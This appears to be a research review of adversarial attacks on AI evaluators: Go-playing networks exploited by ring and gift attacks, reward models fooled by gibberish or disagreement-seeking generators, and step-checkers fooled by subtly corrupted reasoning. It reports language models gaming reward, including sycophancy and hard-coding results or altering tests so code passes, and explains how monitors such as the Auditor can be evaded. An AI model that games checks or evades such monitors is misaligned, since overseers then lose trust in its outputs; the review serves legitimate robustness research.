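The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. KataGo plays an unnecessary stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but superko forbids the move, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The extra stone would gain KataGo nothing even without superko, and the network's inputs already mark the points where superko forbids a move.

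Wu offered an explanation in a reply to *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of this work. The superko rule makes no difference in nearly every position. The shape that the adversary sets up also occurs in normal games, where players place the stones in a different order and the gift is harmless. Wu found that the network's raw outputs for these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. His best guess is that the network learned that the shape is safe but never learned the exception.

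This mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring. The adversary's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine could carry out the gift attack by hand when KataGo played without search, but failed repeatedly when it used 256 and 512 visits. The attack works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search the area long enough to find what follows.

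The gift adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even when KataGo had only 4 visits. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, but the adversary was probably too specialised to steer them there. After Wu added gift positions to the training data, the adversary also lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method relies on people to find positions and write them down. Tseng and colleagues instead used iterated adversarial training, starting with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, KataGo trained until its win rate levelled off.

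KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. About 90% of the training data came from self-play, because those games supplied moves from both sides, while games against the adversary supplied only KataGo's moves. This ratio was based on preliminary experiments, in which KataGo often became much weaker at ordinary Go with 80% self-play data or less, and learned to beat the adversary more slowly with 95% or more.

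Each retrained version soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary plays badly, and it remained vulnerable with very few visits. With 16 visits or more, it typically also beat the earlier adversaries. Its store of training data was large enough to keep the games from every previous round, which guarded against forgetting, although Tseng and colleagues had not planned this.

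With further training, the adversary could still find gaps in each defence. The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had trained only against opponents with up to 512 visits. It had used 26% as much computing as the final KataGo, whose total includes the computing used for the adversaries it trained against.

All nine adversaries used rings, but they varied the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it. One left a very large group inside, others surrounded their inside group with points that the two sides could keep recapturing, and the ninth tended to form a small diamond of stones. A person who knows how to beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat the others, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately.

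The defence was less thorough than the number of rounds suggests. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries were weak, probably because they kept refining a poor attack instead of finding a better one. They also trained slowly, so they never advanced beyond opponents with 16 or 32 visits. Tseng and colleagues doubt whether training against such weak attackers teaches the defender much.

The ninth adversary had played against every intermediate version of the defence, an advantage that an outside attacker wouldn't have. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new adversary against only the final version, starting from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's compute.

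This adversary found its own kind of ring. It leads KataGo to build "bamboo joints", each consisting of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. These joints are normally strong connections, because if the opponent plays in the gap, KataGo can connect on the other side. The adversary leaves many of its own stones where KataGo could capture them on the next move, surrounds the ring, and threatens to split a joint. KataGo should respond by capturing stones, but it connects the joint instead, which fills the ring's last liberty, and it loses the whole ring.

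At 4,096 visits, however, this adversary won only 4% of games and had stopped improving. A second fresh adversary, trained from the original cyclic one, won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The adversaries' slightly larger budget of 600 visits doesn't fully explain the results at 512 visits. When Tseng and colleagues cut that budget to 64, the two fresh adversaries and the gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of their games.

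The final KataGo is not safe even when it searches deeply, since the ninth adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The fresh adversaries therefore missed weaknesses that existed. It is hard to predict how much more training they would have needed, because the original cyclic adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found its strongest attack. A flat learning curve may mean that the attack has reached its limit, or that it will still improve sharply with more training.

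The defence also somewhat weakened the program in ordinary play, although in principle robustness need not reduce strength. At 4,096 visits, the final version lost 66% of its games to the undefended 2022 network, but it was still far stronger than any human.

Some of its weaknesses weren't specific to this way of training. The ninth adversary also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. Two other attacks barely transferred. The bamboo-joint adversary won only 4% of games against the December network at 256 visits, and the cyclic adversary trained against the December network won 5% against the final network from the nine rounds.

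### A different architecture

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. Tseng and colleagues trained this program from scratch and only on self-play games, so it could not learn mistakes from the games of convolutional programs.

At 32,768 visits, its estimated rating was just below the highest that any human has reached. A version with 65,536 visits won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying a notoriously difficult corner opening. Early KataGo networks had the same problem until Wu added positions from that opening by hand.

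The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits without any new training, and 78% at 65,536 visits after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version also beat a small convolutional program that Tseng and colleagues had trained for comparison, so the weakness it exploited wasn't specific to transformers. Both programs became vulnerable early in training and lost more often to the original adversary as they grew stronger at ordinary Go.

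It is doubtful that adding a few layers to the 16-layer transformer would help it judge a whole ring. Tseng and colleagues tested whether depth was the problem by using an 11×11 board, where less information has to travel. In one position, Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program still gave White a 79.9% chance. Swapping one stone broke the ring, and the estimate for White fell to 1.7%. A much deeper transformer or another design might do better.

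*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports some progress with ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. One version defended better against the cyclic adversary than a purely convolutional network with ten blocks. This is evidence that it evaluates known rings more accurately, but an attacker that adapts to ResTNet would be a harder test.

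### What the defences gained

The table lists the main results. The adversary always searched with 600 visits. The last column gives the adversary's training compute as a share of the target's, including the compute for any earlier adversary it started from.

| KataGo version or program | Adversary | Target's visits | Adversary's win rate | Share of target's training cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
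| 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023, hand-written positions | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023, hand-written positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023, hand-written positions | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023, hand-written positions | Fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024, hand-written positions | Oblong ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
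| May 2024, hand-written positions | Oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh, bamboo joints | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh, bamboo joints | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

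The 10% in the first row replaces the earlier estimate of 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training used more compute. The shares for the vision transformer are above 100% because its training took only 563 GPU-days, about a quarter of what the original adversary had used. Fine-tuning the attack took another 409 GPU-days. The attack therefore used a lot of compute relative to its target's training, but it still shows that the new architecture did not remove the weakness.

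Defending against a fixed attack took little compute. All nine rounds of retraining KataGo took 282 GPU-days in total, about 1.3% of the compute used to train the starting network. Afterward, known attacks worked only occasionally or not at all. New attacks also became harder to build, and some failed once KataGo searched more.

Search did not solve the problem, however. Against the strongest adversaries, every defended program needed more visits to win than it needed to beat a copy of itself. None of them passed the human test either, since an amateur can beat the usual cyclic attack by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is captured, and can beat the gift attack by not offering the gift. Pelrine also reproduced several of the attacks without a computer's help. One took more than 20 attempts against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but the oblong ring worked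 on the third attempt at 4,096 visits. The vision transformer was the easiest target, even at 65,536 visits.

In iterated training, finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much compute as training the defence. In the fourth round, training KataGo's defence took 8 GPU-days, and training the adversary's next attack then took 1,195. At the average compute per round, a hundred attacks would take about 57,000 GPU-days, more than KataGo's entire training up to May 2024.

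Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, so they recommend looking for more efficient ways to generate varied attacks. They also suggest training against a population of opponents, or letting a program keep learning while attackers probe it, but they tested none of these ideas.

Wu's comments suggest why the collection might have to be very large. In his reply to *Beyond the Board*, he lists some of the ways rings differ: their size, the liberties of every group involved, whether the group inside is alive, and whether one ring contains another. Each can change who wins the fight, and they combine into an enormous number of cases. An adversary can win with only one of these cases, and once it has found one, training does little to make it find others. The defender therefore learns about only a small part of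 the problem from the adversary's games.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives an example of what the network has to unlearn. A group survives if it has two "eyes", empty points that the opponent can't fill. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a group loops round so that two apparently false eyes keep it alive. People also get this wrong at first but can usually grasp the exception once someone explains it, whereas a network seems to need many examples of each variation.

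### KataGo since May 2024

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge, because of the examples added by hand. He still considers the research problem unsolved, because some unusual combinations of a large ring and other features can mislead the network.

KataGo has changed considerably since the last network that Tseng and colleagues attacked. The update log of KataGo's training project records a larger network in May 2024, which they left out because it would have required changes to their software. Stronger networks followed in March and April 2026, and the April one now helps generate the self-play games. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has also released transformer networks that give significantly stronger analysis at essentially the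 same speed. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was weaker than convolutional networks for the same amount of computing, so their result may not carry over to the new design.

Neither the log nor the announcement includes results from a test against a cyclic adversary. The training project rates its networks by playing them against one another. Rings are rare in these games, so a higher rating is little evidence that a network can withstand the attack.

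## Reward models and other judges of text

A disputed Go position can be settled by playing it out, but no similar procedure settles whether one chatbot answer is better than another. An attack on a judge of text therefore needs a substitute for ground truth, first to reward the generator and then to label what it finds. Researchers have used human readers, a second reward model and the attacked model's own activations, and each choice limits which errors the attack can find.

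### Human attackers and the injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, began with human attackers. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, describes a classifier with a deliberately simple task. A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence story, and the classifier had to reject the sentence if it introduced an injury. Human readers provided the labels because no automatic test can decide whether a sentence introduces an injury.

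Contractors tried to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would accept. Some worked unaided, while others used software that marked the words with the most influence on the score and suggested substitutes. They could write any sentence, including ones that the language model would hardly ever produce. A contractor with the tools needed 13 minutes to find each failure, at a cost of about $8, compared with around $10,000 by random sampling. Most of that saving comes from having a person look for failures on purpose, since the tools only doubled contractors' speed in a later comparison.

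After the classifier was trained on several thousand adversarial examples, contractors with the tools still needed only 26 minutes to find each failure. Newer classifiers caught most of the examples aimed at older ones, while older classifiers missed most of those aimed at newer ones, which suggests that retraining fixed errors without adding many. Redwood later said that its announcement had been too positive given the project's somewhat weak results. A member of the team said that attack had progressed further than defence, and that 4,900 tool-assisted examples weren't many for a network of 304 million parameters.

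The team could also make the classifier strict, with a threshold that rejected more than half of the language model's sentences. This did little harm, because the language model could write another sentence. Readers preferred the unfiltered sentences only 51% of the time. A reward model can't be made strict in this way, because only the differences between its scores matter.

### Disagreement between two reward models

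Bukharin and colleagues replaced the human attackers with a trained generator and the human check with a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers on which the two reward models disagree. Let $R_1$ be the score from the attacked model and $R_2$ the score from the second one, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a prompt $x$, the generator's answer $y$ earns

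$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)\qquad\text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)$$

where $T(x)$ is the average score that the attacked model gives to an ordinary language model's answers to the same prompt. An answer below this threshold always earns less than one above it, but it earns more the closer it gets. The generator therefore has a reason to clear the threshold first.

The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12, so the second model's score dominates. With $\lambda=10$, an answer with $R_1=3$ and $R_2=-1$ earns 13, while one with $R_1=1$ and $R_2=-3$ earns 31. With equal weights, both would earn 4. The generator is therefore rewarded mostly for answers that the second model rates as terrible and the first rates as only better than average. The large weight discourages useless disagreements in which both models rate a good answer highly but one rates it higher.

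The attack depended on both the unequal weights and the threshold. In a synthetic experiment, a large reward model stood in for the true values, and the two smaller models had learned from its preferences. The attack passed the strict test of success on 93% of the training prompts. With equal weights, this fell to 16%. Without the threshold, it fell to zero, presumably because the generator could then write answers that both models scored badly.

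Two reward models trained on similar comparisons will mostly agree on answers like those in the data, but nothing in their training forces them to agree on unusual answers. Disagreement can therefore indicate an error, because an answer far from anything a person preferred is probably bad. The synthetic experiment supports this, within limits. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.70 on the generator's answers but only −0.05 on ordinary answers, where disagreement was nearly useless for telling good answers from bad ones.

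The method fails if the two models share an error. If both overrate flattery, for example, a flattering answer gets a high $R_2$, which counts heavily against it. The generator then learns to avoid flattery, even though a developer would want to know about that weakness. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The method can also wrongly report good answers that the second model underrates.

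People and two large language models compared the generator's answers with ordinary ones to check how often the attacks on real reward models had found genuine errors.

| Attacked reward model | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B | Example of a high-scoring answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeats the prompt |
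| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | Has no punctuation |

Four people judged about 50 pairs for each attack without knowing which method had produced which answer. In their judgment, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms succeeded only 13% to 20% of the time. Llama 405B's verdict on the second model is the outlier in the table, because it agreed with the attack's claims far less often than people did. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial answers may fool language-model judges too, which would make the attack look weaker than it is.

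The weaknesses were largely specific to each model. Attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other, and transfer involving the Skywork model was weak. A developer therefore can't assume much about one reward model from tests of another.

### Retraining without human labels

Because most of the attacks succeed, Adv-RM can label them automatically. It keeps an answer if the target scores it above the threshold and the disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. It uses each of these answers as the rejected half of a training pair, with an ordinary answer that scored above average as the preferred half. Adv-RM adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and trains a new reward model from scratch on the whole set.

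The labels are reliable only if the attacks succeed. If the 79% success rate against the 340B model applied to the training pairs, about a fifth of them would have a wrong or doubtful label. The language models later trained with the reward model also got worse as the number of pairs rose beyond about 1,000. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too similar to one another.

They trained a new generator against each retrained reward model, so the attacker was adaptive. The attack stopped working after two rounds, and they ended the process. But every generator had the same kind of objective and could find only errors that its second reward model didn't share. A different search or second model might have found more. KataGo also resisted some new attackers after nine rounds of training but remained vulnerable to others.

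In policy training, a language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. With an ordinary reward model, the quality of the answers rises at first but eventually falls. With Adv-RM, the language model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps. In the synthetic experiment, its best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a more stable run, which gives a developer more room for error in deciding when to stop. The whole procedure, with two rounds of attack, took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

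*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that labels each answer according to which model wrote it. REFORM starts with two language models, one that follows the preferences in a dataset and one that follows the same preferences reversed. On a safety dataset, the first tends to write harmless answers and the second harmful ones, so the developer knows in advance roughly how good an answer should be.

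REFORM then lets the reward model guide the writing, one token at a time. To produce a bad answer with a high score, it takes the $k$ most probable next tokens according to the reversed model $\pi^-$ and picks

$$\arg\max_{v}\ \big[R(x,\,y_{<i}v)+\alpha\log\pi^-(v\mid x,\,y_{<i})\big]$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far and $v$ is a candidate token. The first term raises the score and the second keeps the text fluent. A mirror-image procedure makes the well-behaved model write good answers that the reward model scores too low, an error that Adv-RM doesn't look for. Nothing has to be trained for the search itself beyond the two language models. The price is a rough approximation, since a reward model learns from complete answers and here has to score unfinished ones. Averaging over all the ways an answer might continue would take too much computation.

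Pathmanathan and Huang apply this to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which they expect to have the most influence on what the reward model learns. This gives them about 2,100 and 3,800 prompts from datasets of 42,537 and 75,077 pairs. They keep a new answer only if it reverses the reward model's ranking, then retrain with the ranking corrected. Steering a well-behaved model towards low scores might also make it write answers that deserve them, so they have another language model, Gemini, check whether the answers are still of the intended kind. REFORM found underrated good answers more effectively than random edits or prompts based on known weaknesses. The simpler methods also worked for finding overrated bad answers.

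The REFORM paper reports that the retrained models were significantly more robust and did as well as before on ordinary comparisons. The robustness test used four kinds of rewriting: padding, capital letters, repeated phrases and misspelled harmful words. None of these came from REFORM's own search, so the test shows some generalisation. But the rewrites don't adapt to the retrained model, whereas a second round of guided search would.

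### An auditor that reads the reward model's activations

A retrained reward model is fixed during policy training, so the language model has thousands of steps to find errors that the retraining missed. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a second network, the Auditor, which checks each answer during training. Its input is the 4,096 activations in the reward model's last hidden layer, and its output is a probability $A$ that the answer is genuinely good.

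The Auditor learns by competing with a language model called the Hacker. Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from ordinary text, the Hacker's reward is

$$R(x,y)+\lambda_A\log A$$

The logarithm is about −0.1 if the Auditor gives an answer a probability of 0.9, and about −4.6 if it gives 0.01. The Hacker therefore does best with high-scoring answers that also get past the Auditor. The two take turns training, with a store of up to 1,000 earlier answers so that the Auditor can still detect earlier tricks. The store keeps answers that are still hard to detect and discards those that have become easy.

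Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers will be good, so treating all of them as exploits would teach the Auditor the wrong thing. Beigi and colleagues select suspicious ones by comparing directions in the space of activations. For each prompt, the data contain a preferred answer and a rejected one. Let $C$ be the cosine of the angle between two arrows that both start at the rejected answer's activations, one pointing to the preferred answer and the other to the Hacker's answer. Let $G$ be the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, relative to the gap between preferred and rejected, with zero as the minimum. The suspicion score is

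$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

An answer with $G=1$ gets a suspicion score of 0 if the arrows coincide and 0.8 if $C=0.2$. A high score is thus suspicious if the answer reached it by an unusual route. The rule misses exploits that move in the same direction as real improvements, which Beigi and colleagues list among their method's limitations.

After this contest, they freeze the Auditor and use it in policy training. The language model's reward becomes $R\cdot A^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ at 2 or 3. Among answers with similarly high reward-model scores, $A$ averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. At these averages, $\gamma = 2$ leaves genuine answers with about 79% of their reward and exploits with about 4%. This multiplication requires scores on a positive scale. If an exploit had a score of −4, multiplying by 0.04 would raise it to −0.16, so developers would have to shift any negative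 scores first.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three language models tested. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user objects, and gaming means writing code that passes visible tests by hard-coding the results or altering the tests.

| Measure | Before policy training | Ordinary reward model | Adv-RM | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | Auditor |
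|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Answer length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The Auditor did best in every row, with almost no loss of helpfulness in the sycophancy experiment (78.6, against 79.2 with the ordinary reward model). Gaming still happened nearly five times as often as before policy training. Adv-RM's results fit the worry about shared errors. Beigi and colleagues say it does less well on these problems because both of its reward models have the biases of the same training data, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, since the methods also differ in other ways.

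The Auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of answers, depending on the problem. On another measure, it rated a random genuine answer above a random exploit 82% of the time, on average. With error rates as low as 4% to 9%, that second figure would be 85% or more for each problem, so the two results must come from different test data. The Auditor is presumably less reliable on the harder set.

Beigi and colleagues do not report training a new Hacker against the finished Auditor. They argue that an Auditor that has faced a Hacker can withstand the milder pressure of policy training, and the results in the table support this for those three problems. The pressure is milder because ordinary good answers also earn a high reward under the policy's formula, $R\cdot A^{\gamma}$. When they gave the Hacker this reward, verified exploits fell from 71% to 44% of its output. A new Hacker trained with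 the logarithmic objective would be a harder test, and nobody knows how the frozen Auditor would perform against it.

The Auditor also detects mainly the kinds of tricks it was trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected padding fairly well, and vice versa, but transfer to or from gaming was not far above chance. The Hacker's behavior transferred more easily. Training it only to game code tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not directly reward sycophancy.

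### Attacks of a kind not used in training

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) mainly examines whether a defence works against other attacks. It treats reward models together with two kinds of network from search engines: retrievers, which pick candidate passages for a query, and rerankers, which order those passages. All three score texts, and an attack on any of them succeeds if it makes a text known to be worse outscore a better one. This criterion avoids the need to define harmful or low-quality text in general.

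Most of their attacks on a reward model take a rejected answer and edit it until it outscores the preferred one. Each step tries 256 edited versions and keeps the best, for up to 512 steps. One attack makes crude changes such as misspellings and deleted words, one uses the reward model's gradient to choose which tokens to swap, and one takes plausible replacement words from a language model. Another attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises at all.

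For training, Tamber and colleagues make one such change to an answer $y$, call the result $\tilde y$, and add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\ R(x,\tilde y)-R(x,y)\big)^2$$

The penalty is zero if the change lowers the score, as it should. If the altered answer gains 2 points, the penalty is $4w$. No labels are needed, because a random misspelling or an irrelevant sentence never makes an answer better. Their strongest defence applies this penalty to crude changes, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, and adds small worst-case disturbances to the numbers that represent each token.

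The table compares a reward model without adversarial training with the combined defence. In the averages, a failed attack counts as 512 steps.

| Attack | Success before | Average steps before | Success after | Average steps after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Crude changes | 93.3% | 98 | 62.7% | 276 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% | 94 | 64.7% | 272 |
| Replacements from a language model | 99.3% | 49 | 97.0% | 83 |
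| Inserted sentence | 2.33% | – | 0.03% | – |

The training left out only the attack that used a language model's replacements, and that attack still succeeded almost every time. It needed more steps than before, so the training gave some protection against it, but far less than against the attacks it included. In all three kinds of network, training against a single attack also gave limited protection against others. For example, defences against swapped words often did little against inserted sentences. Training reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases barely helped.

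Some of those 97% may not be errors. A language model that replaces dozens of words in a rejected answer could fix the mistake that made it worse, and the definition of success doesn't account for this. This is less of a concern for the crude attacks, since scattered typos rarely improve an answer.

Tamber and colleagues reran the search on each defended model, so the attacks could adapt to it. However, they did not train a generator, and each search started from scratch on a single answer. They also found that a search with fewer steps makes a model look more robust than it is, which is a reason to distrust low success rates from short attacks.

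Defending the reward model modestly improved the policies trained on it. Gemini 3 Flash compared answers from copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on the defended and undefended reward models. At medium training strength, it preferred the copy trained on the defended model in about 46% of comparisons and the other copy in 40% to 43%, depending on how strongly a penalty held the models near their starting point. The rest were ties. The defended reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed.

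### What attacks still find in 2026

Zhang and colleagues' shuffled gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers on a top-ranked reward model built on Llama. It also worked on one built on Qwen, where 93% of the gibberish answers beat GPT-5's. The attack can work without shuffling the vocabulary. In another version, the generator writes ordinary tokens and the researchers decode their ID numbers with a different model's vocabulary, which also produces nonsense. On the Llama-based model, 97.6% of these answers beat GPT-5's. The first 1,792 tokens of these answers scored about +7 on average, while the full 2,048 scored more than +30. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the text has to be long enough, but cutting an answer short also removes its ending, so the higher score could come from the ending rather than the length.

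They tested no defence but suggested adversarial training on these examples as future work. Gibberish is easy to filter, since any decent language model assigns it a very low probability. In normal policy training, the penalty for drifting from ordinary text would make such answers hard to reach. The attack is therefore better evidence of how wrong a reward model's scores can be than of what a carefully trained chatbot will do.

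An attack can also produce readable answers. Many developers grade chatbots by prompting a general-purpose language model to act as a judge. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki et al., 2025) trains a generator to write preambles, short texts given to the answering model along with the user's question. The answering model stays frozen, and the generator's reward is the judge's score for the resulting answer. The judge isn't given the preamble, so it has no inserted text to detect. The trained generator also raised scores with answering models and judges that weren't used in training, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain the gains. However, a good preamble could raise a score by improving the answer, so a higher score is not necessarily an error.

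*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of answers. Each pair has a good answer and a similar, fluent one with a single known flaw, such as a made-up authority, a missing step in the reasoning or a reply to a slightly different question. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys wrote or revised the good answers, GPT-5-mini added the flaws, and law students reviewed every pair. The flawed answers are on average only 1% longer than the good ones, so a reward model can't do well or badly just by favouring length. The other 419 pairs come from an existing test.

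Liu and colleagues tested eight openly available reward models on 967 pairs reserved for testing. The models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Some results on particular flaws were much worse. When the flawed answer was the same advice without its caveats, one model with 3 billion parameters scored the careful version higher in only 21% of pairs. Larger models weren't reliably better. One with 20 billion parameters averaged 80%, less than a 3-billion-parameter model from another family.

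No attacker searched for these pairs, so they test a reward model for known weaknesses but don't show what a search aimed at that model would find.

HARVE is the repair that Liu and colleagues propose, and it needs no retraining. A reward model of this kind computes its score as $w\cdot h$, where $h$ is the list of activations in its last layer and $w$ is a fixed list of weights. For each type of flaw on which a model does badly, they take the training pairs where the flawed answer won, and average the difference between its activations and those of the good answer. This gives a direction $v$ that the reward model mistakes for quality. They then edit the weights:

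$$w' = w-\alpha P w$$

where $P$ projects onto the space spanned by the chosen directions. Everything else in the network stays the same.

The effect of $\alpha$ is easy to work out. A direction $v$ inside that space is its own projection, so

$$w'\cdot v=(1-\alpha)\,w\cdot v$$

With $\alpha=1$, moving along $v$ no longer changes the score. With $\alpha=1.25$, the same move lowers the score by a quarter of the amount it used to raise it. Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each model on a small development set.

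Across the eight models, the average rate of correct rankings on the flaws that the edit targeted rose from 62% to 86%. The paper's summary states a gain of 21 points, but the individual results average 24. The better of two fine-tuning methods reached only 70% with the same pairs. On flaws the edit didn't target, five models improved slightly and three got slightly worse.

Liu and colleagues chose values of $\alpha$ from 1.1 to 2.5, so all eight edited models penalise the features they used to reward. By the same formula, moving in the *opposite* direction raises the score, and at $\alpha=2.5$ it does so one and a half times as steeply as the original error did. A reward model that once overrated confident advice without caveats might, after the edit, overrate advice with too many. A fixed set of pairs in which the flaw is always a missing caveat can't reveal this, but training a language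 model against the edited reward model could. Liu and colleagues did not use the edited reward models in policy training or train an attacker against them.

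## Checkers of step-by-step reasoning

When an attack on a reward model seems to succeed, people or a second model have to confirm it. But in mathematics and programming, a simple program can often do this by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code on a test case. Developers still need a learned checker, because they have answers only for the training problems and want to judge solutions to new ones.

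A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of grading the whole solution by its final answer. To label one step, a developer can have a solver continue from it several times and count the right answers. If the solver succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts from the original step but only 1 of 10 from an altered version, the alteration very probably introduced an error. *SPC* (2025) describes a game built on this idea. A "sneaky generator" alters correct steps, and an alteration counts only if it lowers the solver's success rate. A critic then checks the altered step. The generator gains a point if the critic accepts the step and gets a negative reward if the critic catches the error.

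Producing such labels takes only computation, but they measure how much a step hurts the solver rather than whether the step is valid. A wrong step looks harmless if the solver works around it, and a correct step can look harmful if it leads to a calculation that the solver can't finish.

### A generator that corrupts correct steps

Juneja and colleagues label steps without a solver. They start from MATH, a set of problems with written solutions, and their generator rewrites one correct step at a time. A program then checks that the rewrite is between half and twice the length of the original and that the edit distance between them is at most 35%. It uses computer algebra to test whether the two steps are equivalent, and it also checks for different numerical results, division by zero, inconsistent units and theorems applied outside their conditions. No language model decides the label, so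 persuasive wording can't change it. But the written solution is the only standard, so the program may label a valid step as wrong because it uses a different approach.

The generator's scoring (1 for an accepted error, 0 for a rejected one, −1 for a correct step) determines how subtle its errors should be. If a rewrite is wrong with probability $p$, and the checker accepts wrong rewrites with probability $a$, the generator's expected reward is

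$$pa-(1-p)$$

Crude attempts at an error that are always wrong but fool the checker 10% of the time have an average reward of 0.1. Subtler attempts that fool the checker half the time when they are wrong average 0.2 if 80% of them are wrong, but −0.1 if only 60% are. Subtler attempts therefore increase the generator's average reward only if they are reliably wrong.

One training problem shows how the errors change. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. After an odd roll, all its odd numbers double, and after an even roll, all its even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability of rolling a 2 on the second roll. In the correct step, two faces are odd and four are even, so the first roll is odd with probability 1/3 and even with probability 2/3.

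After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted and claimed three odd faces. After 1,000, it misread the rules and doubled every number. After 3,000, it correctly found that the chance of a 2 is 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then took the plain average and got 1/4. The right answer is 2/9, because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one. The arithmetic in the corrupted step is correct, and only the method of combining the results is wrong. The example doesn't fit the 35% limit, because this rewrite shares almost no wording with the correct step printed beside it. It may have replaced a later step of the solution.

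Both networks start from Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Half of the reasoning steps used to train the checker are correct steps from the written solutions, and the other half come from current and past versions of the generator. Training took 72 GPU-hours, while the strongest earlier method in the comparison took 60.

### What the equilibrium theorem proves

Each player's payoff $U$ has two extra terms, each with a weight of 0.01:

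$$U'=U-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+c_H H(\pi)$$

The first penalises a strategy $\pi$ for drifting from the pretrained model's strategy $\pi_0$, and the second rewards varied output. Juneja and colleagues prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium, assuming that each player can choose any probability distribution over a finite set of outputs. This is a standard result under that assumption, and it doesn't limit how many errors the checker makes at the equilibrium. Real networks can represent only some of these distributions, and Juneja and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not claim to be able to find the equilibrium.

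A second theorem guarantees fast convergence if the game is "strongly monotone". The paper justifies this condition by arguing that the extra terms make each player's payoff strongly concave in that player's own strategy. That would be enough in a zero-sum game, but this game is not zero-sum, because both players lose a point when the checker rejects a correct step. Suppose two players choose numbers $x$ and $y$ and earn $xy-\tau x^2/2$ and $xy-\tau y^2/2$ respectively. Each payoff is strongly concave in that player's own number. Yet with $\tau=0.01$, if both players start at 1 and follow their gradients, they move away from $(0,0)$, the only equilibrium. The theorem therefore needs a stronger assumption than the paper justifies.

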